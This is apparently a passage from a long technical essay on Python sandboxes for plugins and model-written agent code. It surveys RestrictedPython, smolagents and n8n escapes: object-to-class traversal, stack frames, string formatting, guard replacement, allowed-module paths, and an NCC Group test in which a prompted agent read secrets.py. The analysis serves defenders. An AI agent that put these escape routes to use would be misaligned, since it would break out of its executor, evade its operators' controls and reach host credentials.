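RestrictedPython has to recognise every piece of syntax that can read or change an object. Python's syntax grows, so RestrictedPython's maintainers compare each new version's grammar with the last and write a handler for each new kind of syntax node. The compiler rejects any node without a handler, so new syntax is unavailable, rather than unguarded, until its handler is written. A mistake in a handler can still create a security hole. The normal interpreter runs the compiled code, so arithmetic, loops and errors behave as they do in ordinary Python. The interpreter has to be CPython, the standard one, because RestrictedPython can't enforce its restrictions on others.

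LocalPythonExecutor's developers have the larger job of reimplementing much of Python, and any operation they haven't written raises an error. In *Agents Notebook*, a forum thread about an early Hugging Face interpreter, users found that the interpreter lacked `while` loops and couldn't read attributes. pytherpreter, a package later extracted from smolagents, lists support for asynchronous code and for square-bracket lookup on custom objects among its improvements. Missing features are easy to notice, but if the executor performs an operation slightly differently from Python, a plugin may return a wrong number without any error.

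Both approaches also fail to check operations performed by code outside the plugin. The expression `"{0.__class__}".format(x)` reads the `__class__` attribute of `x`, but the attribute's name is inside a string and Python's compiled C code performs the read. A rewriter finds no attribute access to rewrite, so RestrictedPython's default guard refuses `format` altogether. django-moo documents a similar open gap. Its write guard refuses dictionary keys that start with an underscore, but a dictionary's `update` method inserts them from C code. The project reports no obvious way to exploit this, and closing the gap could break legitimate programs.

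Zope's developers tried to address the problem by guarding objects as well. untrustedpython's *Untrusted interpreters* describes a system in which a plugin receives results inside a security proxy, a wrapper that checks each operation on the object it contains. Results of those operations get proxies too. The plugin receives only basic objects, such as strings and numbers, directly. Zope's compiler still turned attribute lookups into guarded calls because, as Eby (2005) explained in *zope.security.untrustedpython compiler*, a plugin could otherwise find "an indirect escape route" through the attributes of a basic object.

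### What plugin authors give up

Under RestrictedPython, plugin authors can't use names that start with an underscore, which Python programmers conventionally give to private helper functions. Their classes can define only a few special methods, such as `__init__` and the comparison methods. If the host uses the package's `full_write_guard`, plugins can normally write only to dictionaries and lists, so the `report.total` line above would fail for an ordinary `report` object. *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, from the Zope-based content management system Plone, adds that the host needs the plugin's source code and that the restrictions make plugins harder to test.

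These restrictions matter less for code that a model writes for one task. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs in a very small subset of Python. The programs can't contain `while` loops, `with` statements, classes or `lambda` functions, and they can import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. The validator still rejected fewer than 1% of the programs. When it rejects one, the agent sends the original question directly to the data source, so the user still gets a result. A model writing for a broader range of tasks would presumably hit the limits more often.

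In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested a more general system that, like LocalPythonExecutor, evaluates model-written Python node by node. They used 164 safe programs and 470 into which a language model had inserted dangerous code. STELP blocked all the dangerous programs and correctly ran 98.1% of the safe ones. The inserted code was mostly plain examples of known mistakes, such as endless loops or calls to `eval`, so the perfect score shows that STELP handles careless code well but is little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who has studied the sandbox.

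### The cost in speed

The documentation for RestrictedPython and LocalPythonExecutor gives no timings, but their designs suggest that LocalPythonExecutor is slower. RestrictedPython adds a function call to each guarded read or write and leaves everything else at normal speed. Its developers worried about even that overhead, and Zope's CVS log from 2001 shows them storing the guards in local variables, which Python can look up quickly. LocalPythonExecutor runs several lines of its own Python for every operation in the plugin. Asteval, a tool for mathematical expressions that works the same way, is "often 4x slower than Python" by its developers' estimate.

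Shinde and colleagues timed 262 programs, running each one 30 times in STELP and 30 times directly in Python. The median program took 0.19 milliseconds longer in STELP. The mean delay was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down much more, the worst by 520 milliseconds. Among the individual statements they timed, `while` loops had the largest delay, at 0.11 milliseconds.

The currency converter performs a few operations and then waits for an exchange-rate service, so its user would not notice the slowdown. A plugin that processes millions of rows would be noticeably slower, and in LocalPythonExecutor a `while` loop would hit the limit of one million iterations. The usual remedy is to give the work to a numerical library such as `numpy`, whose compiled code runs at full speed. The host must then authorise `numpy`, which lets the plugin reach a large library and everything its objects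 refer to.

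## Known escape routes and their repairs

Public databases record many escapes from Python sandboxes, including one through `numpy`. Each flaw has a CVE number, an identifier shared across databases, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical. The flaws differ in detail, but they all arose because the sandbox relied on one of the same few false assumptions. Blocking only the reported path leaves open the others that depend on the same assumption, while a repair that makes the assumption true closes them all.

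### Approving a module for one purpose

Approving a module for one use also permits its other uses, which developers can easily overlook. One example in Hugging Face's course on agents, which has more than 100,000 sign-ups, lets an agent import six extra packages, including `json`, `numpy` and the data-analysis library `pandas`. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, tested that list for the security company NCC Group.

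Williams told a smolagents agent to use only those three packages to read Python files such as `config.py` and `secrets.py`. In a second test, the agent had to create a new file containing a line of Python. Each test succeeded in some runs but not all. An attacker who controlled part of the prompt could use the same method to read and overwrite an agent's source code, and the agent would run the new code the next time it started.

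This attack works without a bug in smolagents. Reading and writing data files is a normal function of `pandas` and `numpy`, so an executor that looks for forbidden modules doesn't block it. Williams recommends keeping smolagents' default list and writing a specific, constrained tool for each service or database the agent needs. Williams also considers a container or a remote executor essential for production.

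Agenta, an open-source platform for building applications based on language models, had a different problem with `numpy`. Its server ran user-supplied evaluators, programs that score a model's output, through RestrictedPython in its own process and let them import `numpy`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026), evaluators could reach Python's `inspect` module through `numpy`'s code for masked arrays, which are arrays with some entries marked as invalid. From there they could get the table of loaded modules, and then `os`, so any user who could log in could run commands on the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-27952, affected Agenta versions before 0.48.1, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026) lists its severity score as 8.8.

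GCVE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026) attributes the flaw to Agenta's decision to treat `numpy` as safe, not to a bug in RestrictedPython. No name on the path starts with an underscore, so RestrictedPython's default guard would let a plugin follow it. A guard that refuses every module missing from the allowlist would have blocked this path, but not `numpy`'s own functions for reading and writing files.

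Agenta fixed this by removing `numpy` from the list of approved libraries. That closed every path through `numpy`, but evaluators could no longer use it, and Agenta could have made the same mistake with the next library it approved. In version 0.60, Agenta removed RestrictedPython and began running evaluators in a different way.

Developers often can't approve only part of a package. In smolagents, approving a package also approves all its subpackages. Its maintainers thought requiring developers to name each subpackage would be safer, but they chose this rule as more practical, according to release notes reproduced by Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable software.

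### Reaching a forbidden module through an allowed one

An import allowlist works only if a plugin cannot use a module that it cannot import. But a plugin that can import `json` can reach `sys` through `json.codecs.sys` without importing it, and Agenta had a similar path through `numpy`. smolagents' LocalPythonExecutor already checked values as well as imports, but CVE-2025-5120 let code bypass both checks.

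OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) describes how an attacker can use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The flaw came from checking only the final value of an expression. It was reported in version 1.14.0 but affected every version before 1.17.0.

Version 1.17.0 also checks modules that the code reaches partway through an expression. This nearly makes the assumption true for modules, but the protection is weaker for functions. Hugging Face says the check on returned values blocks dangerous modules and functions, such as `os.system`, `exec` and `shutil`, so somebody has to identify the dangerous ones first. If an approved library has its own function for deleting folders, the executor will run it unless somebody has listed it as dangerous. In the same announcement, Hugging Face warns that running Python locally is "NEVER 100% safe".

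CVE-2025-5120 has a severity score of 9.9 in the PYSEC record and 7.6 in OSV's record under the CVE number. Both scores assume the same damage to data and systems. The higher score also assumes that the attack needs no user action and that the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, while the lower score assumes the opposite on both points. The higher score better fits an agent that holds valuable keys and reads web pages unattended.

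### From any object to its class

A plugin can escape even if the host gives it no modules, only numbers, text and a few simple functions. Every Python object has special attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores. Through these, the plugin can get from an object to its class, then to the class that one extends, and so on up to `object`, where every such chain ends. It can then use `object` to list the classes that extend it directly, including ones that the agent and its libraries have defined. In a running agent, that list is long and usually includes a class whose methods give access to `os` or can start a program.

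Before version 1.21.0, smolagents checked attribute names incompletely, which left this path open (CVE-2025-9959). Natan Nehorai of JFrog found the flaw. JFrog's demonstration uses an executor with no additional imports and no tools, so a shorter import list would not have helped. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) scores the flaw 7.6 and notes that the attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code.

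When Hugging Face blocked calls to special methods in version 1.21.0, it also announced that the executor was still "not fully isolated" and told developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor, as JFrog also advises. But GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2025 entry for a serious flaw in smolagents' remote executor, which rebuilt objects from untrusted data and so let attackers run code.

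*CVE-2026-4963*, a March 2026 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the repair in 1.21.0 as incomplete. It places the remaining flaw in the executor's functions for `+=`, function calls and `with` statements. Python can carry out all three by calling special methods on the objects involved, so a program can trigger such a method without naming it. The security company Snyk describes a similar flaw in which the plugin defines a class with its own `__str__` method, which Python calls to turn an object into text. The attacker's code runs on the host when something converts the object.

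GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) scores the remaining flaw 6.3 and lists every version up to a development build of 1.25.0 as affected. The person who reported the flaw contacted Hugging Face but received no answer. In May 2026, GitLab still had no fix to recommend. It is unclear whether version 1.26.0, released in June, contains one.

RestrictedPython bans attribute names that start with an underscore, which prevents a plugin from going directly from any object to its class. However, the ban only blocks dangerous attributes whose names start with an underscore.

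### Stack frames

Python's stack frames don't follow that naming convention. A stack frame is the interpreter's record of a function call in progress. It holds the function's local variables, gives access to its built-in functions, and refers to the caller's frame. A generator is a function that produces values one at a time and pauses in between. Programs can read a generator's frame through its `gi_frame` attribute.

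In RestrictedPython, a plugin could use a running generator to read the generator's own stack frame, then move from each frame to its caller's. Debian's *CVE-2023-37271* explains that the plugin could continue past the point where the host had started the restricted code and reach the host's own frames, which gave it access to the host's variables and unrestricted built-in functions.

Xiao explains in *CVE-2023-37271* that the compiler accepted the attributes involved because none of them starts with an underscore. Xiao, who found the flaw with Laurence Lee, reports that it let attackers run code on some systems that use RestrictedPython, including Zope and Redash. Xiao gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9, while MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-37271* (2023), gives it 8.4 and rates the attack as complex.

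The gap was known before 2023. In *Be Careful with Python's New-Style String Format*, Ronacher (2016) published a sample guard that refused names with a leading underscore. Ronacher warned in a code comment that in Python 3 the guard should also hide attributes such as `cr_frame`, the coroutine equivalent of `gi_frame`. A coroutine is a function that can pause while it waits for something.

RestrictedPython fixed the flaw in versions 5.3 and 6.1. Its *Changes* describes the repair as forbidding "some attributes" that give access to internals, which makes it a blocklist. It covers the frame attributes the maintainers knew about. If a later version of Python adds another frame attribute with an ordinary name, somebody has to notice it and extend the list.

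Errors also pass from a function to its caller, and a plugin can use them to stop the host. Asteval, the evaluator for mathematical expressions, caught ordinary errors at the sandbox boundary but missed a few special kinds, such as the one Python uses to exit a program. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package*, a plugin could raise one of these and end the application's process. A host can close this route completely by catching every kind of error at that boundary.

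### String formatting

Python's `format` method can read an attribute named in the text it formats without calling a guard. Ronacher drew attention to this after it turned out to bypass the sandbox of Jinja2, a template library. In Ronacher's example, a web application lets a user choose the text it uses to report an event. The user's text contains a placeholder that leads from the event to one of its methods, then to the names in the method's module, and finally to the application's secret key. The application fills in the placeholder and displays the key. The danger comes from objects whose classes are written in Python, because their methods refer to many other objects. Numbers and other objects that CPython implements in C reveal little when formatted this way.

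RestrictedPython's default guard had blocked `format` on strings since 2017, but plugins could use the same feature in other ways. OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023) lists the related method `format_map`, access to `format` through the string class instead of an individual string, and the `Formatter` class in the standard `string` module. RestrictedPython fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.3, in versions 5.4 and 6.2; all earlier versions had it. Similarly, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075* (2026) reports that AccessControl, Zope's permission package, had a safe version of `format` and blocked `Formatter` but left `format_map` unprotected.

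The `string` module appears in two more RestrictedPython advisories. It looks harmless because it mostly contains constants such as the letters of the alphabet, and Plex's default allowlist includes it. RestrictedPython offers hosts a stand-in that passes requests to the real module but blocks access to `Formatter`. Since Python 3.10, the `AttributeError` raised for a missing attribute has included a reference to the object that lacked it. A plugin could therefore ask the stand-in for a name that didn't exist, catch the error, and get the real `string` module from it. OSV's *CVE-2024-47532* (2024) scores this flaw 8.7. RestrictedPython fixed it in version 7.3, and hosts that couldn't upgrade could withhold `string`.

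The most recent of the three, CVE-2026-76825, dates from September 2026. GCVE's *Restrictedpython* explains that it affects hosts whose own import policy gives plugins the real `string` module or a `Formatter` object. `Formatter` looks up attributes in ordinary library code, which RestrictedPython has not rewritten. While `format` only copies information into text, the `get_field` method of `Formatter` returns the object itself, which a plugin could use to open files or run code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.4, and RestrictedPython fixed it in version 8.4.

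Each of these repairs blocked one more way to use the same feature. Ronacher's fix instead replaces the formatter with one that passes every attribute read through a guard, so the host's rule applies whatever the text contains. The sample code doesn't guard item lookups, so a host would have to add that check. Plugins can often avoid the problem by using f-strings, a newer notation in which the expressions are part of the source code, so RestrictedPython's compiler can rewrite them.

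Other library functions read attributes that a plugin names in a string. One is `attrgetter` in the standard `operator` module, so a host that approves `operator` has to withhold that function or wrap it in a guard.

### Replacing the guards

RestrictedPython's rewritten code looks up each guard by name. When a plugin's function runs `_getattr_(report, "total")`, Python looks for `_getattr_` among the function's own variables before the names the host supplied. The compiler therefore refuses guard names, and it has to do so everywhere Python lets a program create a name.

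Python 3.8 introduced positional-only arguments, which a caller can pass by position but not by name. According to GitLab, RestrictedPython checked the names of the other four kinds of argument but not this one, so a plugin could use a positional-only argument to replace the guards for reading attributes, looking up items, writing and printing. The flaw, CVE-2026-55830, affects all versions of RestrictedPython before 8.3.0 and has a severity score of 8.3.

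The compiler rejects syntax nodes that have no handler. Positional-only arguments got past this rule because Python added them as a new field on the existing node for a function's arguments, which already had a handler.

The bypass removes the host's access policy, but any further damage depends on the application. GitLab gives the example of an application that handles a plugin's objects unsafely, such as by storing them with `pickle`. An attacker could combine that weakness with the bypass to run code on the host.

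Version 8.3.0 adds the missing check, which closes only this instance. The maintainers had made similar repairs in 2010, when they added a check on the names that `from x import y` creates, and in 2019, when they banned `from x import *`. A sandbox has to keep its guards where the plugin's names can't replace them to close the whole class. LocalPythonExecutor does this by building the checks into its own code and keeping the plugin's variables in a separate table.

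### Bugs in the interpreter

Even a perfect set of guards depends on the interpreter running Python correctly. CPython is a large program written in C, and a bug in it can let a plugin misuse memory without importing a forbidden module or reading a forbidden attribute.

CVE-2025-22153 involves `except*`, which Python 3.11 introduced to handle several errors that occur together. RestrictedPython allowed it from version 6.0, released in November 2022. CPython's implementation had a type confusion bug, so the interpreter could treat an object of one type as another and misread its contents. GCVE lists Python 3.11 up to 3.13.2 as having the bug, and RestrictedPython 6.0 up to 8.0 as open to a bypass through it. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.9.

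According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), RestrictedPython's maintainers believed the bug was in Python itself, whose developers had already fixed it in some versions. The maintainers still removed `except*` in version 8.0 in January 2025, partly because they thought plugins had little use for it. The removal protects hosts that still run an older Python. The maintainers' usual review of new syntax could not have revealed the danger, because `except*` is harmless if the interpreter implements it correctly.

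No release of RestrictedPython can rule out escapes through interpreter bugs, since any feature it allows may trigger a bug that nobody has found. Allowing fewer features reduces how much interpreter code a plugin can reach. Switching to another interpreter exchanges one set of bugs for another, and Monty, a newer interpreter made for model-written code, has had a memory bug too.

### Routes, assumptions and repairs

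| Route | Failed assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed module with wide authority (`numpy` in Agenta, `pandas` in smolagents) | Approving a module grants only the use that the developer had in mind | Remove the module or replace it with a narrow tool; closes the route for that module only |
| A forbidden module within reach of an allowed one (smolagents, CVE-2025-5120) | A plugin can't use a module that it can't import | Check the value at every step of an expression; closes the class for modules, less so for functions |
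| Special attributes that lead to an object's class (smolagents, CVE-2025-9959) | Harmless objects lead only to other harmless objects | Block calls to special methods; a later advisory found this incomplete |
| Stack frames (RestrictedPython, CVE-2023-37271) | Dangerous attributes start with an underscore | Forbid the known frame attributes by name; new ones need new entries |
| String formatting (RestrictedPython, CVE-2026-76825) | Every attribute read appears in the plugin's source code | Refuse each unsafe method, which closes instances, or use a formatter that calls the guards, which closes the route for formatting |
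| Guards replaced by a plugin's own names (RestrictedPython, CVE-2026-55830) | The compiler checks every place where a plugin can create a name | Check the missing kind of argument; closes the instance, while guards outside the plugin's reach would close the class |
| Interpreter bugs (RestrictedPython, CVE-2025-22153) | The interpreter runs allowed code correctly | Remove the affected feature and update Python; closes the instance |

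## Can restricted Python ever be a security boundary?

A security boundary has to stop someone who is trying to cross it. RestrictedPython and smolagents have both needed repairs year after year, and many of Python's developers think the repairs will never be enough. They argue that the plugin and the host share one object graph, so a sandbox inside the process must guard every path through it, while an attacker needs only one unguarded path. They also argue that new versions of Python add paths, and that even permitted types such as strings depend on a large amount of C code, where a bug can give a plugin control of the process.

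Developers reached this view after several attempts failed. The earliest was part of Python itself.

### rexec and Bastion

Python used to come with a sandbox. Its `rexec` module ran untrusted code in what Python's *Restricted Execution* calls a "padded cell", and its `Bastion` module gave that code limited access to chosen objects. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used both modules to run small programs from web pages.

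The host gave the untrusted code a separate set of built-in functions, much as the currency converter's host does. If the interpreter found that code was running with non-standard built-ins, it treated the code as restricted and blocked its access to certain attributes, such as an object's `__dict__`. Today's interpreter doesn't do this, so RestrictedPython can't rely on it.

Python 2.2 then introduced "new-style" classes, which can extend built-in types such as lists, and these broke the restrictions. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), wrote in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* that older versions had security problems too, but that the new holes were "big enough to drive an airplane carrier through". In January 2003, he announced that he would disable both modules because the project lacked the resources to fix them.

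The decision affected PostgreSQL, a database that let its users write functions in Python and relied on `rexec` to restrict what those functions could do. Reifschneider warned its developers in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*. One of them, Tom Lane, replied that they would have to reclassify Python as an untrusted language. This would make it much less useful, he wrote, because few database administrators "of average paranoia levels" want to give their users superuser access.

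### Three years on pysandbox

In 2009, a developer called Tav tried to revive the interpreter's restricted mode. According to a discussion started by van Rossum (2009), Tav believed that only three attributes still leaked and offered a six-line patch. Tav also wrote a sandbox and challenged Python's developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner still thought the idea was promising, added more protections, and released the result as pysandbox in June 2010.

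Stinner (2013) reports in *The pysandbox project is broken* that, three months after the release, somebody found that sandboxed code could escape by changing its own table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked common ways to change a dictionary, including `del dict[key]`, but sandboxed code could still change one through `dict.__init__`. More flaws appeared seven months later.

In 2013, a security contest produced two new escapes in less than a day. One used the built-in function `compile`, which lets the caller name the file that the source code supposedly came from. If the code has a syntax error, Python's error report shows the matching line of that file. A plugin could therefore name any file on the disk and read it one line at a time.

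This convinced Stinner that pysandbox was "broken by design". Blocking `open` was not enough if an unrelated function could also read files, and Stinner considered it unacceptable to remove source lines from Python's error reports. The protections also made the sandbox nearly useless. Programs could not delete a dictionary entry, and the host could not pass them its own objects. Stinner advised developers to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox instead.

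In a message that Coghlan (2013) reproduced in *The pysandbox project is broken*, Josiah Carlson instead suggested starting with what is safe and exposing only that. Pysandbox had started with all of Python and removed the dangerous parts, so each repair was followed by another escape. Carlson expected anyone who took his approach to end up writing a new Python runtime.

### The 2016 challenge

On 8 April 2016, Jon Ribbens invited the python-dev mailing list to break a stricter sandbox that ran inside the existing interpreter (Ribbens, 2016, *Challenge*). The sandbox withheld built-ins such as `open`, `type` and `__import__` and inspected the plugin's syntax tree. Ribbens wanted to know whether the approach was "basically sound" or "fundamentally unworkable".

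Readers broke Ribbens's sandbox almost immediately, and he repaired it. By 12 April, he believed the approach could work with few or no built-ins if the sandbox also refused names that start with an underscore or with `f_`, as many stack frame attributes do. A host that passed objects to the plugin would also need to wrap them in proxies.

Stinner (2016) replied that the exploits in the thread proved otherwise, and added one that used `functools`, a standard module. That exploit counts against a sandbox with an import allowlist, and Ribbens's allowlist had 23 modules at the time. The exploit doesn't refute Ribbens's claim about a sandbox that offers almost nothing, because it depends on a module.

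### Can a smaller language avoid the problem?

The premise about the shared object graph does not apply to a small enough language. *Challenge* (Angelico, 2016) gives the example of an evaluator that handles only numbers and operators and forbids all attribute access. Its programs cannot traverse the object graph, so it is safe as well as useful.

Part of the currency converter would fit in such a language. If the host fetched the exchange rate and parsed the reply, the plugin could be the single expression `amount * rate`. But a host that needs only arithmetic has little reason to use restricted Python. Stinner (2016) recommended writing a calculator from scratch, because its developer can control every operation and set limits. In restricted Python, the expression `2**(2**100)` uses up the machine's processor time and memory without calling any function.

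The converter as written imports two modules and calls a host function, so it again shares objects with the host. Angelico pointed out in 2014 that developers who start from nothing have a gigantic job to do before their language is suitable for applications.

### Can an allowlist cover every path?

Steven D'Aprano (2016) made the best case for an allowlist in *Challenge*. Python's strings have 44 methods whose names don't start with an underscore. Ribbens could check them all, permit those that return strings, and block any that give access to the host's names. The amount of C code behind a method would not matter, because a method like `isdigit` can return only true or false.

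This would work for most methods, but `format` is one of the 44, and it would pass the check because it returns a string. It can still copy a secret key from the host's memory into that string. An auditor therefore has to know what each method reads as well as what it returns, and has to repeat the work for every permitted type and module.

D'Aprano also objected that people were holding Ribbens to a higher standard than the makers of operating systems, whose security features have bugs too. This is a good objection, since a boundary can be useful without being perfect. But its maintainers need to treat escapes as defects and fix them, and Python's developers have not taken on that job. Python's *Security policy* states that documented functionality, such as `exec` running arbitrary code, is not a vulnerability.

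In the forum thread *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, one participant complained that programs can get around `MappingProxy`, a read-only wrapper that Python puts around a class's dictionary. Another answered that nobody should care, because the wrapper is meant to prevent accidental changes, not deliberate ones. Anyone who maintains a sandbox in CPython has to work around such design decisions.

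### Can a sandbox keep up with Python?

When Tav proposed reviving restricted mode, the developer Benjamin Peterson warned that later versions of Python would introduce "new subtle ways to circumvent the guard". New-style classes had already made it possible to circumvent `rexec`, and positional-only arguments later did the same for RestrictedPython.

RestrictedPython rejects unfamiliar syntax, but this covers only some of these changes. A host could avoid new paths by staying on an old version of Python, but it would eventually stop receiving fixes for interpreter bugs, which also threaten the sandbox.

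Those bugs are the hardest part of the argument to answer. Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C in the two main directories of Python 3.4, and about 20,000 lines in 2016 for the string type alone. CPython's source code includes a folder of short programs known to crash the interpreter. In a message quoted by Turner (2016) in *Challenge*, Ribbens accepted that a Python sandbox needs an interpreter without bugs that let an attacker run code.

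Crashes don't always lead to an escape. In 2009, van Rossum argued that they hardly mattered on App Engine, the Google hosting service where Tav wanted to run the sandbox. Most known crashes stopped the process before an attacker could do anything more, and App Engine restarted it. But App Engine had its own protection against forbidden system calls, and Tav's sandbox was an additional barrier inside it. A crash is more worrying without such an outer boundary. David Wilson, quoted by Ribbens, wrote that almost any crash gives a "truly evil user" an opportunity to take control.

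### Does it matter if the author is only careless?

The argument applies only when someone is trying to escape the sandbox. If a plugin's author is just careless, an import allowlist and a reduced set of built-ins are enough to stop the usual mistakes.

Restricted Python can therefore protect a host from accidents, and a language limited to calculator-style expressions can also resist an attacker. But the case against relying on it to stop a malicious author is convincing when a plugin can use ordinary Python syntax, several modules and host functions. Such a sandbox could be free of escapes, but nobody has a practical way to show that one is, and the track record gives little reason to assume it.

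An agent that runs model-written code can't assume the code is merely careless, because prompt injection can make it malicious. In *Sandboxing Python*, Rigo (2012) approved of removing `rexec` because such tools give people "a false sense of security", and wrote that CPython should not be the only line of defence where security is a serious concern.

### What Python's developers say now

Python's developers still advise against sandboxes inside CPython. In a thread about subinterpreters (additional interpreters within one process), a user asked about extending them into sandboxes. Several people who had tried to build a sandbox replied that they had been "burned". One was Brett Cannon, whose attempt led to `importlib`. He suggested running a build of CPython for WASI, a system interface for WebAssembly programs.

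According to another reply, developers can sandbox the Python language by writing a less capable interpreter for it, but they can't sandbox CPython, the standard implementation, from inside because of how it is built and how much it lets programs inspect.

Python Security, a guide to the language's security model, also recommends putting CPython into a sandbox, "not the opposite". It shows how easily harmless code can have hidden effects with the text `'\N{Snowman}'`, which stands for a single character but makes Python import the `unicodedata` module.

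In March 2026, Python's developers also changed the documentation of `eval`, which evaluates an expression given as text. *Warn that overriding __builtins__ for eval is not a security mechanism* (StanFromIreland, 2026) proposed the change because the existing text suggested that users could ignore an earlier warning. Ned Batchelder, a reviewer, wanted blunt wording to scare off people who don't understand the risks. The currency converter's host replaces the built-ins in the same way for `exec`, so its import check should not be its only protection from a malicious plugin.

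### The escapes from n8n

n8n is an open-source platform for automating work across different online services. Its users can add their own Python through a component called the Code node. Like an agent, n8n holds stored credentials that this code should not be able to read.

n8n first ran the Python in Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to WebAssembly. OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) reports that a user who could edit a workflow could escape and run commands on the host with n8n's privileges. Version 2.0 replaced Pyodide with a native Python runner, which n8n's *2.0 breaking changes* presents as an improvement in security and performance. Users who couldn't upgrade could switch to the native runner as a workaround.

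The native runner checks each program's syntax tree and lets operators list the modules that programs may import. Less than a month after the Pyodide advisory, JFrog published an escape from this runner. The attack combined string formatting with exception handling, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026). Corgea's *n8n has a Python sandbox escape* describes a second escape, fixed a few versions later. In February, NVD's *CVE-2026-27494* attributed a third to weak restrictions on built-in objects.

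Two more escapes followed. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026) and Corgea's *n8n* describe them without naming the technique, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) dates the second to 16 June. On the same day, GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) reported a way to bypass the syntax-tree check and expose the runner's own variables.

| Published | Flaw | What failed | Severity | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
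| 26 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68668 | Pyodide sandbox | 9.9 | 2.0.0 | OSV |
| 18 January 2026 | CVE-2026-0863 | Native runner: string formatting and exceptions | 8.5 (JFrog), 9.9 (NVD) | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 | GCVE |
| Early 2026 | CVE-2026-25115 | Native runner | High in external mode | 2.4.8 | Corgea |
| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2026-27494 | Native runner: built-in objects | 7.1 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | NVD |
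| 4 May 2026 | CVE-2026-42234 | Native runner | 7.1 | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 | OSV |
| 16 June 2026 | CVE-2026-49444 | Native runner | 8.5 | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 | Corgea |
| 16 June 2026 | GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp | Native runner: syntax-tree check | 5.0 | 2.25.7, 2.26.2 | GitLab |

The two scores of 7.1 use a newer version of the scoring system than the 9.9s, so they don't show that the sandbox was getting stronger. The table also doesn't show how often attackers used these flaws. Two days after CVE-2026-0863 was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded only a demonstration of the attack. Still, the native runner, which n8n had introduced partly to improve security, had five escapes and a bypass of its syntax check in about five months.

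### How the runner's mode changed the damage

The damage from an escape depended on where the native runner ran. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under n8n's own user account, so code that escapes the Python restrictions has the same access as n8n. According to n8n's *Set up task runners*, that includes stored credentials. In this mode, CVE-2026-0863 let an ordinary user take over the whole installation.

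In external mode, the runner is in a separate container beside n8n. The same flaw let an attacker run code in that container but not in n8n, so GCVE describes the impact as significantly reduced. The attacker might still read or interfere with other tasks on the same runner, as NVD notes for CVE-2026-27494. The Python restrictions failed in both modes, but the container kept the attacker away from n8n's keys.

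n8n's documentation has become more direct about this. In December 2025, n8n's *Task runners* said only that internal mode was not recommended for production. The current guide calls it "insecure by design", and n8n plans to remove it. Internal mode was still the default in mid-2026, so an operator who left the setting alone got the weaker arrangement.

### How smolagents changed its description

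Hugging Face changed its description of LocalPythonExecutor over a similar period. In early 2025, it called the executor "more secure" than the ordinary interpreter and reported that it had never seen programs run there damage the environment. It also admitted that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure. Its guide suggested that an attacker would have to tamper with the model before the user obtained it to produce a malicious program, and that this was unlikely with a well-known model from a trusted provider. The guide overlooked prompt injection, which works even on a model that nobody has tampered with.

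By version 1.13.0, Hugging Face had added a warning that no solution is completely safe, but it still called the executor more secure. GitLab's advisory for CVE-2025-5120, which came later, describes the executor as a "core security boundary" that the flaw had undermined.

In its June 2026 documentation for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face writes that the executor "is not a security sandbox", although it still restricts what model-written code can do.

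### What maintainers still claim

RestrictedPython's maintainers describe it as a tool that helps developers define a trusted environment and run untrusted code in it, not as a sandbox or a secured environment. The host's developers write the policy, so they are responsible for defending any claim that the finished system is secure.

untrustedpython, a design that came out of Zope, goes further and states that an untrusted interpreter "assures" that code can reach the host's assets only through security proxies. This assurance does not cover processor time or memory, where protection depends on the interpreter. It also holds only if the proxies are correct and the interpreter has no exploitable bugs.

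n8n's own pages disagree. n8n's *Harden task runners* still states that "Code node executions are secure" and presents external mode as a way to strengthen them further. The setup guide warns that with internal mode, anyone who can edit a workflow could potentially read the database, the encryption key and the stored credentials.

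## Making an import a grant of specific powers

Josiah Carlson expected a safe Python sandbox to need a new runtime, and Pydantic, a company that makes tools for Python developers, has written one, an interpreter called Monty. Monty starts a plugin with no access to files, the network or other programs, and an import gives the plugin only what the host supplies. WebAssembly and some JavaScript systems follow the same principle.

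### Capabilities and permission lists

A capability is a reference that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. A Unix file descriptor is one example. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The process can pass the descriptor to a second process, which can then read the file even if its own account has no permission to open it.

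A permission list separates the name of a resource from the right to use it. Any program can contain the text "notes.txt", and the system decides whether to open the file by looking up the requester's permissions. The currency converter's import allowlist also works this way. `checked_import` looks up a name and returns the whole module, along with everything reachable through it.

The difference matters most when one program acts for another. Suppose the host lends the converter a function called `save_report(path, text)`. The function runs with the host's authority, so the kernel checks whether the host may write to that path. If the converter passes the path of the agent's settings file, the function overwrites the settings. Security researchers call such a function a confused deputy, because it accepts a file name from a caller that has no right to the file and then uses its own authority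 to access it. In a capability design, the host would open one report file and lend the converter a function that writes only to that file, so the converter would have no way to name any other.

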